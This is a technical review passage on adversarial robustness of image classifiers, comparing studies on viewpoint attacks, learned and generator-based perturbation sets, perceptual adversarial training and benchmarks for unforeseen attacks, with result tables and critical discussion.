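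The pictures were realistic enough for Inception-v3 to correctly label 83.2% of the objects' common views, compared with 77.5% of real ImageNet photographs. But when Alcorn and colleagues chose poses at random, it labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of them. Across all the objects, its wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Brighter or darker lighting made little difference.

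The 3.09% figure probably overstates the fault, because some random poses would confuse people too. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling arbitrary poses an ill-posed task. A fairer test starts from a pose that the classifier gets right and changes one rotation or position value at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis, and a sideways shift of two pixels could be enough. Few people would change their answer after such a small rotation.

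Alcorn and colleagues also compared three ways of searching for a pose that produces one particular wrong label. Every search began from the best of 300 random poses.

| Search | How it chooses the next pose | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws new poses at the most promising distances | 78% |
| Estimated gradient | Nudges each number up and down, renders both pictures and compares the losses | 92% |
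| Differentiable renderer | Computes the gradient through the renderer itself | 32% |

An ordinary renderer has no useful gradient because it contains abrupt steps, such as deciding which surface a pixel shows. A differentiable renderer smooths those steps. Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. Its pictures were also of lower quality, so the 32% is hard to compare with the other results. The estimated gradient did well even though the loss has many separate peaks, as it does for flat rotations. This may be because the search started from the best of 300 random poses, and so began on a high peak. In concurrent work, Liu and others used a differentiable renderer to change a scene's lighting and make tiny changes to an object's shape.

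Other networks also failed on most of the bad poses. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and showed them to two other ImageNet classifiers, which misclassified more than 99% of them. An object detector trained on different data was wrong on 75.5%.

They then trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on bad poses of the 30 objects together with the usual ImageNet photographs. The table gives its median error rate on random poses, including those of seven objects held out of training.

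| Objects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

Training almost solved the problem for the school bus in the training set but did little for a different school bus. On the held-out objects, errors made with more than 70% confidence fell from 48.2% to 33.3%. With only one 3D model per class, AlexNet could lower its loss by learning the details of that model. Alcorn and colleagues thought many more objects might help, but they expected a greater benefit from networks with some built-in representation of three dimensions.

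### A spread of bad camera angles for each object

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, ran the larger experiment, using 1,000 synthetic objects they had collected, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects from each class and tested on the tenth. For each object they also trained a neural radiance field, a small network that learns from pictures of an object taken from many sides and can then draw it from a new angle. The attacker moves the camera, again with three numbers for rotation and three for position.

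For each object i, the attacker chooses a probability distribution pᵢ over viewpoints instead of a single viewpoint:

**min over θ of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[ L(f(R(v)), yᵢ) ] + λ × H(pᵢ) }**

Here v is a random viewpoint from pᵢ, R(v) is the picture of the object from v, and E averages the loss over such viewpoints. H is the entropy of pᵢ, which is higher when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ is the weight on that entropy. Without the entropy term, pᵢ could shrink to a single bad angle, and the classifier might learn that angle and stay weak at the others. Each pᵢ is a mixture of 15 bell-shaped distributions, so it can cover several separate groups of bad angles. An earlier attack, ViewFool, used a single bell-shaped distribution.

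Training begins with an ordinary classifier and goes as follows:

1. The program searches for a bad distribution for every training object. At each of 50 updates, it draws the object from 100 random viewpoints and uses the losses to estimate which change to the distribution would raise the average.
2. On each later pass through the data, it updates only one randomly chosen object per class, with ten updates.
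3. It draws viewpoints for every object. Half the time it uses the distribution of another object in the same class, because the bad angles for one sofa are much like those for another.
4. It trains the classifier on the resulting pictures, mixed with 32 ordinary ImageNet photographs for each one.

These shortcuts make the method practical. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, reports that ViewFool needed eight hours per object on one processor and the new search needed three minutes.

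The next table shows results for two kinds of network, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B/16. "Attacked" means the new search chose the camera angles for the held-out objects.

| Training | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Common views of the objects | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
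| Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Worst-case views, single bell | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| Worst-case views, 15 bells | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

This time the protection reached new objects, and clean accuracy barely moved. Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference from Alcorn and colleagues' result to their search method, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Ruan and colleagues used nine objects per class instead of one, kept the camera at roughly the same distance, and limited two of its three angles. Random views of those nine objects raised ResNet-50 from 9% to 34%, so some of the gain comes from having more objects. Worst-case search added another 26 points, and replacing the single bell curve with 15 added only about one more.

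Ruan and colleagues also published ImageNet-V+, a test set of 100,000 bad views. A ViT-B/16 with worst-case training scored 75.49% on it, while the best of 40 other models scored 29.37%. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the training set came from the same 1,000 objects. The test set is more informative about models without worst-case training. BLIP-2, a large model trained on pictures and text, labelled 83.8% of the objects correctly from ordinary viewpoints and 57.9% from the bad ones, even though the search for bad views had targeted a different network. A version of CLIP, also trained on pictures and text, fell from 76.2% to 48.5%. Both models are now several generations old, but the results show that training on huge collections of photographs had not removed the weakness by 2023.

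### Learning the attack set from pairs of pictures

A renderer can simulate changes in camera angle because programmers understand the geometry. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) address changes that we can photograph but can't specify mathematically. They learn the attack set from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same room under a different lamp.

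Their tool is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks that train together. The encoder looks at both pictures and summarises the change as a list of numbers, z. The decoder, g, receives x and z and tries to rebuild x̃. The prior network looks only at x and predicts which values of z are plausible. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the encoder when its values of z stray from the prior's prediction. Afterwards the developer can set the encoder aside and define the attack set as

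**S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }**

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, after the prior network's prediction has set its centre and scale. Small values of z stand for typical changes, and a larger ε admits stranger ones.

With this definition, projected gradient descent can search over changes such as weather, because z can change in small steps. The program follows the gradient through both the classifier and the decoder, and shortens z to length ε whenever it becomes longer than that.

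A learned set might miss the real changes or fill up with irrelevant ones, so Wong and Kolter state two conditions for a good one:

- **Necessary subset.** For a real pair (x, x̃), S(x) must contain some picture x′ whose distance from x̃ is less than a small number δ. An attacker who searches the set can then come close to the real change.
- **Sufficient likelihood.** If z is a random draw from the permitted region, the average probability that the decoder gives to x̃ must be at least some level δ. Random draws from the set are then useful as extra training pictures.

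Wong and Kolter prove that an autoencoder that does well enough on its training objective meets both conditions, with error limits that tighten as the objective improves. They add that real autoencoders may never reach the ideal limits. A developer can also measure both quantities on pairs held back from training, which is an advantage over a hand-written list that comes with no test of its coverage.

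Neither condition ensures that every picture in the set keeps the original label. A set containing every possible picture would satisfy the necessary-subset condition perfectly. It would do poorly on the likelihood condition, because random draws from it would hardly ever resemble x̃. But a set can meet both conditions and still include some pictures that people would label differently.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and 12 kinds of severe corruption, including blur, fog and coarse pixels. The "new corruptions" in the table are three other kinds absent from training. The evaluator attacked by searching the learned set under two limits on z. Half of the real corruptions had a z within the smaller limit (3.9), and three-quarters had one within the larger (10.2).

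| Training | Clean | Same corruptions | New corruptions | Attacked, ε = 3.9 | Attacked, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Norm-bounded (ℓ∞) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| The corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst case in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

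Training on random samples from the generator worked better than training on the corrupted pictures it had learned from, even for accuracy on clean pictures. This may be because the generator can blend one corruption into another, which gives the classifier more variety. Searching for the worst case then added 12 points against the strongest attack but made almost no difference on ordinary corruptions, old or new.

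A second experiment used photographs of about 1,000 real scenes, each taken under 25 kinds of lighting. The model had to label the material in each part of a picture. Worst-case training scored higher than training on the photographs themselves against the strongest attack (35.4% versus 27.1%), but lower on real photographs with different lighting (41.7% versus 45.2%). A developer who is concerned about changes in lighting and has no reason to expect an attacker would do better to train on the photographs.

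### Learning the change without pairs

Matching pairs are easy to make when a program adds the blur, but they are hard to collect for weather, because traffic and shadows change before the snow arrives. Robey and colleagues avoid the need for pairs by training an image-translation network on two unmatched, unlabeled collections of pictures, one in the original condition and one in the new condition. The network learns to change a picture's condition while keeping its content, and the settings δ control the result, from a dusting of snow to a blizzard.

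They offer three algorithms for training a classifier with the finished generator:

- *Model-based data augmentation* draws several values of δ at random and trains on all the resulting pictures.
- *Model-based robust training* also draws several values at random but trains on the picture with the highest loss, much like the worst-of-ten method for rotations.
- *Model-based adversarial training* follows the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, as projected gradient descent does for pixels.

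On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions, these algorithms raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over other training methods in conditions such as snow, frost and changed contrast. On other collections, including road signs and house numbers, the largest gains over the best existing classifiers were 20 to 30 points. Robey and colleagues also chained two generators to prepare a classifier for two changes at once. In another test, a generator trained on one collection of pictures still gave useful protection on a different collection.

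They describe the new conditions as "out-of-distribution", which is true of the classifier's labelled training pictures, but the generator had learned from unlabelled pictures of the change. Most of the competing methods did not use such pictures, so part of the algorithms' advantage comes from extra information. That does not explain the whole advantage, because the algorithms also beat domain adaptation, a family of methods that also learn from unlabelled pictures of the new condition.

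### Worst case or random draw

Once a generator exists, the way to use it that takes the least computation is to draw random settings and train on the results, without an attacker. *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) compared this with a search for settings that fool the classifier. Both methods used StyleGAN, a generator that makes realistic pictures of faces, cats or cars from a list of numbers. The search converts a photograph into such a list, then finds directions in which changing the numbers alters one attribute, such as lighting or head angle. It moves the numbers along these directions until the classifier makes a mistake or the change reaches a limit. The random version adds random noise to the same numbers.

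| Task | Ordinary training | Pixel-level adversarial training | Random changes | Worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: glasses | 96.82% | 95.86% | 97.12% | 98.11% |
| Faces: gender | 90.32% | 91.41% | 91.56% | 93.10% |
| Faces: smiling | 84.16% | 84.28% | 86.12% | 86.33% |
| Faces: age | 79.76% | 79.81% | 81.79% | 80.18% |
| Faces: identity | 75.87% | 75.69% | 76.16% | 77.02% |
| Cats | 92.36% | 92.50% | 93.25% | 94.15% |
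| Cars | 90.10% | 91.05% | 90.69% | 92.86% |

Worst-case changes beat random ones on six of the seven tasks, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and did worse on age by 1.6. Wang and colleagues describe an improvement of about 8 points over pixel-level adversarial training, but the largest gap in their tables is 2.25. The tables give accuracy on test pictures, but not accuracy under attack or how much the results vary between training runs. Some of the lead comes from a refinement that adapts the strength of the change to each photograph. Without it, worst-case changes beat random ones on only five tasks.

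Together with the earlier results, this suggests that the worst-case search is worth doing mainly when the test is also a worst case. The search added 26 points for Ruan and colleagues' ResNet-50 at the worst camera angles and 12 for Wong and Kolter's classifier at the largest ε. On pictures not chosen to cause errors, it added at most a point or two.

The loss on age may point to a further problem. If a generator occasionally makes a young face look old, the picture's label becomes wrong and the classifier's loss on it is very high. Random draws will seldom include such a picture, but a search for high loss may readily find it, and the classifier then trains on a wrong label. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they limit the size of the changes to keep the pictures realistic. Gokhale and colleagues' generator also produced pictures that no longer matched their labels.

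### From the generator's pictures to the world

The main objection to this view is that a generator can make only the kinds of change that its builders programmed or its training pictures contained. Ruan and colleagues measured this problem most clearly, by testing the same ResNet-50 classifiers on pictures from other sources.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Random views | Worst-case views |
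|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic objects, attacked | 8.98% | 33.52% | 59.61% |
| ImageNet-V, bad views found by ViewFool | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
| MIRO, 120 objects from all sides | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| CO3D, everyday objects from many sides | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| ObjectNet, photographs with unusual poses and viewpoints | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |

The classifier gained 50 points on the generator's own pictures but only 1.5 on ObjectNet. Some of this difference is expected, because the ObjectNet photographs were not chosen to be the worst for this classifier, and they differ from ordinary ones in more than viewpoint. But ObjectNet leaves plenty of room for improvement, and if training had made the classifier insensitive to viewpoint, it should have gained more there. On real videos of five kinds of object, the gains ranged from half a point for shoes to 5.5 points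 for cameras.

Wong and Kolter's results on new corruptions are the best evidence on the other side. Accuracy on these corruptions rose from 68.1% with ordinary training to 89.9%, almost as high as on the corruptions that the generator had learned. But the new corruptions, one each from the blur, weather and digital families, closely resembled the old ones, and training on the original corrupted pictures already gave 85.0% accuracy on them. A learned set seems to cover changes that fall between or close to its examples, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to cover a different kind of change.

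Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, addresses the harder case in which a classifier is tested on pictures from a source absent from training. It reports state-of-the-art results on problems of this kind, including medical imaging. In one of its later methods, a generator learns how pictures differ among several known sources. This still relies on the new source differing from the known ones in roughly the way the known ones differ from one another.

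Mathematical guarantees are limited in the same way. Ruan and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to viewpoints by adding random noise to the camera's settings and averaging the classifier's answers. If one label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees with high probability that it will remain the top label for every viewpoint within a certain radius. Worst-case training raised the average radius for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 allows a turn of up to 3, 7 or 18 degrees, depending on the axis.

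The theorem applies to images rendered by the neural radiance field, so the guarantee does not cover a real object that looks different from its rendering. The averaging also needs a radiance field of the specific object, and a car will not have one for a lorry that appears on its camera for the first time. A norm-bounded guarantee covers a narrower range of changes, but it holds for any photograph, because adding a number to a pixel value requires no model of the world.

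The same boundary determines whether this approach can reach a familiar object in a strange place. A renderer allows the background to be changed, and Alcorn and colleagues suggest searching over backgrounds, lighting and several objects together, although their own experiments kept the background plain. Such a search could choose only from backgrounds that someone had supplied. A generator trained on fog and snow cannot move a sofa to a glacier, but a text-to-image generator can produce that scene from a written description.

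## Third view: train on one broad set to cover attacks nobody listed

The third view is that the developer should train on one attack set broad enough to contain most of what attackers will try, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Hand-written lists, simulators and generators all need someone to name or photograph the change beforehand. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses ad blocking to show why defences must withstand attacks that their developers have never seen. Advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers, and each blocker has trained only on the previous generation of tricks.

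Let S(x) be the set used in training and T(x) the set available to the real attacker. If T(x) lies inside S(x), the worst input in T(x) cannot have a higher loss than the worst input in S(x). A model with a low worst-case loss over S(x) is then safe against this attacker, and the developer doesn't need to know what T(x) is. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) call an attacker "foreseen" if T(x) lies inside S(x), and "unforeseen" if T(x) contains all of S(x) and more. The developer therefore wants the largest S(x) that a program can still search and whose pictures keep their labels.

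### Adding attack sets together

The simplest broad set is the union of several narrow ones. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against four attacks, separately and together. The first is the usual ℓ∞ attack, which may change each pixel value by at most eight levels. The second limits the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. The other two warp the picture slightly or shift its colours. In the last column of the table, a picture counts as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks.

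| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warps | Colour shifts | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warps | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Colour shifts | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, one at random each time | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
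| All four, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| All four, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

Training against one attack leaves a model vulnerable to others, even when all the attacks make only small pixel changes. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy against them but only 3.7% against ℓ2 attacks.

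The last two rows use methods that Tramèr and Boneh proposed in 2019. Both methods run every attack on each picture. One then trains on the average of the losses, and the other trains on the attacked version with the highest loss. The highest-loss method protects best against the union of the attacks. Its clean accuracy is 10.8 points lower than with ordinary training, but only 2.8 points lower than with ℓ∞ training alone. Robustness to each separate attack drops more, with accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks falling from 49.0% to 25.7%. Training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

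Some of the loss comes from the way the program combines the attacks. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found a better balance among three norms on handwritten digits. Their model kept 58.4% accuracy against the union, while earlier approaches reached 42.1% at best. But training on a union of listed attacks still protects poorly against attacks outside it. The best union-trained model in the table kept 1.1% accuracy under a new attack designed by Laidlaw and colleagues, described below.

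### A distance based on what people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different broad set, containing every change too slight for a person to notice. No program can compute exactly what people notice, so they use a substitute called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which other researchers had introduced in 2018. It compares two pictures as follows:

1. The program runs both pictures through an image classifier and records the output of every layer. Each output is a grid, with a list of numbers at each position that describes what the network has detected there.
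2. It rescales each list to length 1, so that only the pattern of numbers matters.
3. At each position, it computes the squared distance between the two pictures' lists, then averages these over the grid.
4. It adds up the averages for all the layers and takes the square root.

If φ(x) stands for all the rescaled lists joined into one, the distance and the attack set are

**d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ and S(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }**

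To check LPIPS distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers about 2,800 pairs of pictures. Workers saw each picture for one second, with a quarter of a second between the two, and said whether the pictures were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This is good evidence that the distance ranks kinds of attack correctly, but weaker evidence about any single picture, because the correlation is between averages.

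Searching this set is harder than searching a norm-bounded one, because there is no quick way to find the nearest permitted picture when a neural network measures the distance. The strongest of the new attacks replaces the limit with a penalty and looks for the picture x′ that maximises

**L(f(x′), y) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)**

Here L is how far the highest-scoring wrong label is ahead of the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the attack set and grows steadily outside it. The program adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, until the attack produces a picture within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of the attack that skips this adjustment. Some of its training pictures fall slightly outside the set, which does little harm, and training takes only slightly longer than norm-bounded adversarial training. The network that measures the distance can be a separate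 one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier being trained.

In the next table, "all listed" means the four attacks above for CIFAR-10, and those four plus a JPEG compression attack for ImageNet-100. The perceptual training used none of these attacks.

| Data | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warps | All listed | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Union, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
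| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
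| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

On ImageNet-100, perceptual training raised accuracy against all five attacks from 12.3% to 32.5%. On CIFAR-10, it did at least as well as union training in a quarter of the time, and a model trained this way with AlexNet features withstood warps better than a model trained on warps. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring how much each attack changes an image. Changes that people find about equally visible differ greatly in size under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, so a norm limit that covered them all would have to be huge. Under LPIPS their sizes are similar, so one moderate limit covers them.

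This training lowers clean accuracy well below the 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 89.1% on ImageNet-100 that an ordinary classifier reaches. Dai and colleagues also point out that the perceptual set already contains a large part of the listed attacks, so those attacks are less unforeseen than they seem.

The last column shows that under the strongest perceptual attack, the most robust models kept only 9.8% and 2.4% accuracy, so they never became robust over the set they trained on. The method's theoretical argument, that safety over S(x) brings safety over everything inside it, therefore does not apply to them. They did improve against the listed attacks, but that is an experimental finding and the theory does not guarantee it.

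### Benchmarks for unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues built a test for this kind of defence, with the rule that developers must not train on its attacks. The attacks are fog, snow, warps, changes to JPEG compression, striped texture noise (called Gabor noise) and pixel changes with a limited ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of all the changes. In each case a gradient search chooses the details, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. The score for an attack A adds up the model's accuracy at six strengths and compares it with the best that training on A itself achieves:

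**score(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies after training on A)**

A score of 100 means the model does as well against an unfamiliar attack as a model trained on that attack. The table gives some ImageNet-100 results, with ℓ∞ limits stated as the number of levels by which each pixel value can change.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
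|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, limits 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, limits 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Beyond a limit of about eight levels, stronger ℓ∞ training improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks but made the model weaker against everything else. Testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this decline. Training on both norms took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and raised the mean score by only 0.2. Kang and colleagues also tried AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training picture and uses no attacker. It raised the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy.

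A 2023 revision under the same title, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expanded the collection to nineteen attacks. The main test reports average accuracy at medium strength on eight of them, including overlaid wood grain, coloured polygons, coarse pixels and bands of shifted colour. Because most of these changes are easy to see, Kaufmann and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, who chose the correct label for 95.4% of the unaltered pictures and 91.2% of the attacked ones. The raters were correct on only 80.2% of the pictures with bands of shifted colour, so some of the models' errors on that attack may be excusable.

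| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, large | None | 86.1% | 27.7% |

The best model, DINOv2, had no adversarial training. It learned from a very large collection of unlabeled pictures, and its result suggests that general progress in computer vision brings some robustness to unforeseen attacks. However, when Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with ℓ∞ changes, projected gradient descent left it with 15.3% accuracy, but stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced that to 0.0%. The eight attacks in the benchmark also rely on projected gradient descent, so a better search might lower the 27.7% score too.

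Perceptual training did less well here than in Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests. On ImageNet-100 it scored 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for the best ℓ2 model, and its clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher. One likely reason for the weaker result is that polygons and wood grain are easy to see, so they fall outside a set of barely visible changes.

Several other methods also improved unforeseen robustness on CIFAR-10. Training with noise from a network that learns to generate it for several norms at once reached 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training. Plain ℓ∞ training on about a thousand times as many images, produced by an image generator, reached 51.5% and kept clean accuracy at 92.4%. On this evidence, more training data can improve unforeseen robustness as much as a specially designed method.

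All these gains were measured against an attacker who searches for the worst case. When Kaufmann and colleagues chose the details of the same eight attacks at random, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained one kept 43.2%. Much of the gap comes from the ℓ2-trained model's lower accuracy on clean images, but a developer worried about ordinary bad weather would still be worse off with that model.

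### When robustness transfers from one set to another

Experiments like these cannot tell a developer in advance which unlisted attacks a model will withstand. Dai and colleagues looked for a condition that would. They split the model into a part h that turns a picture into a list of features and a part that turns features into an answer. The variation of h over an attack set N is

**V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]**

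This measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two permitted versions of the same picture, on average over pictures. Suppose the model trains on S(x) and then meets a larger set T(x). If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

**L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)**

The constant σ limits how much the answer can change for a given change in the features, and ρ limits how much the loss can change for a given change in the answer. The proof starts with x′, the picture in T(x) with the highest loss. Its features differ from those of x by at most the largest distance that V measures, so its loss exceeds the loss on x by at most ρ × σ times that distance. Since x belongs to S(x), the loss on x is no higher than the highest loss in S(x).

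The developer cannot compute V(h, T) because T is unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, s, that limits variation over the larger set T based on variation over the training set S: V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h the model might learn. The function must be increasing, with s(0) = 0. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over S(x) lowers the limit on the extra loss over T(x).

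Whether an expansion function exists depends on the two sets. For ordinary training, in which S(x) contains only x, it generally does not, because every h has zero variation over a single picture, whatever it does elsewhere. For norm-bounded sets and features that are a weighted sum of the pixels, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists and is a straight line, provided that the weights do not respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. They have no such proof for neural networks, so they measured 315 saved versions of their networks for each source set and drew the lowest straight line that lay above all the points. When the ℓ∞ limit doubled from 8 to 16 levels, the line had a slope of 1.72. When the training set was a small ℓ2 set and the attacker could also use ℓ∞ changes, the slope was 16.12, which makes low variation in training much weaker evidence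 of low variation under attack.

The theory leads to a new training objective, which adds a penalty for variation to the usual worst-case loss on each picture:

**max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ × max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖**

A second gradient search finds the pair x′ and x″ that are furthest apart. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10. "All attacks" combines ℓ∞, ℓ2, warps and colour shifts. The ℓ∞ limit is slightly larger for the first four rows than for the last four.

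| Training set | Weight λ | Clean | Warps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0 | 82.8% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 72.9% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 85.2% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| Perceptual, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, ε = 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 44.9% | 24.9% |
| Perceptual, ε = 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 64.5% | 27.8% |
| Perceptual, ε = 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 61.8% | 28.8% |

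The penalty helped in every case, and it gave the best compromise with the smaller perceptual set. That model came within four points of the highest accuracy against all attacks and kept over 12 points more clean accuracy than the model that scored highest. With the larger set, the penalty also raised accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%. With ℓ∞ training, it lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on the extra loss can be very loose, and that the method works only where an expansion function exists. Their work doesn't suggest such a function from small pixel changes to a new scene. A network's features could stay steady under every small change to a photograph but change considerably when the background changes, so whether such training helps with new backgrounds needs to be tested.

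### Why a new background falls outside

The main objection to a perceptual set is that it includes only changes that look small, while many changes that look large also leave the label the same. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves place visible patches outside the set.

By a rough estimate, replacing a photograph's background moves it outside even the larger limit in the table above, which is 1. Suppose that LPIPS uses a network with five layers, that a sofa fills 30% of the photograph, and that the squared distance between the two pictures' lists is 1 at positions where the content changes and 0 elsewhere. Replacing the background changes 70% of the positions in every layer, so the distance is √(5 × 0.7) ≈ 1.87.

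Raising the limit does not solve this. Under the same assumptions, replacing the sofa with a lorry and leaving the living room unchanged gives a distance of √(5 × 0.3) ≈ 1.22. Any limit large enough to include the sofa on a glacier therefore also includes the lorry in the living room, still labelled "sofa". Real networks do not respond so evenly, but the problem remains whenever the object is smaller than its surroundings, because the distance measures how much of the picture has changed, not whether the change affects the object that determines the label.

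### Measuring direction as well as size

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) also criticises perceptual distances, because they rely on a network that attackers can fool too. It offers a possible alternative, a threat model called Projected Displacement, which is based on whether a change moves a picture towards another class.

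Think of each picture as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. A direction u from the picture x is unsafe if travelling far enough along it reaches a picture with a different correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance along u at which the label first changes. A change δ to the pixels then has the threat

**d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(0, ⟨δ, u⟩) / g(x, u)**

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the picture along u. If the label changes after 10 units in some unsafe direction and δ moves the picture 4 units that way, the threat from that direction is 0.4. The attack set contains every change whose threat is at most ε.

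Under this definition, any δ that changes the correct label has a threat of at least 1, because δ itself points in an unsafe direction and goes at least as far as the point where the label changes. A set with ε below 1 therefore contains no wrongly labelled pictures, however large its changes are, whereas norm limits and LPIPS offer no comparable guarantee.

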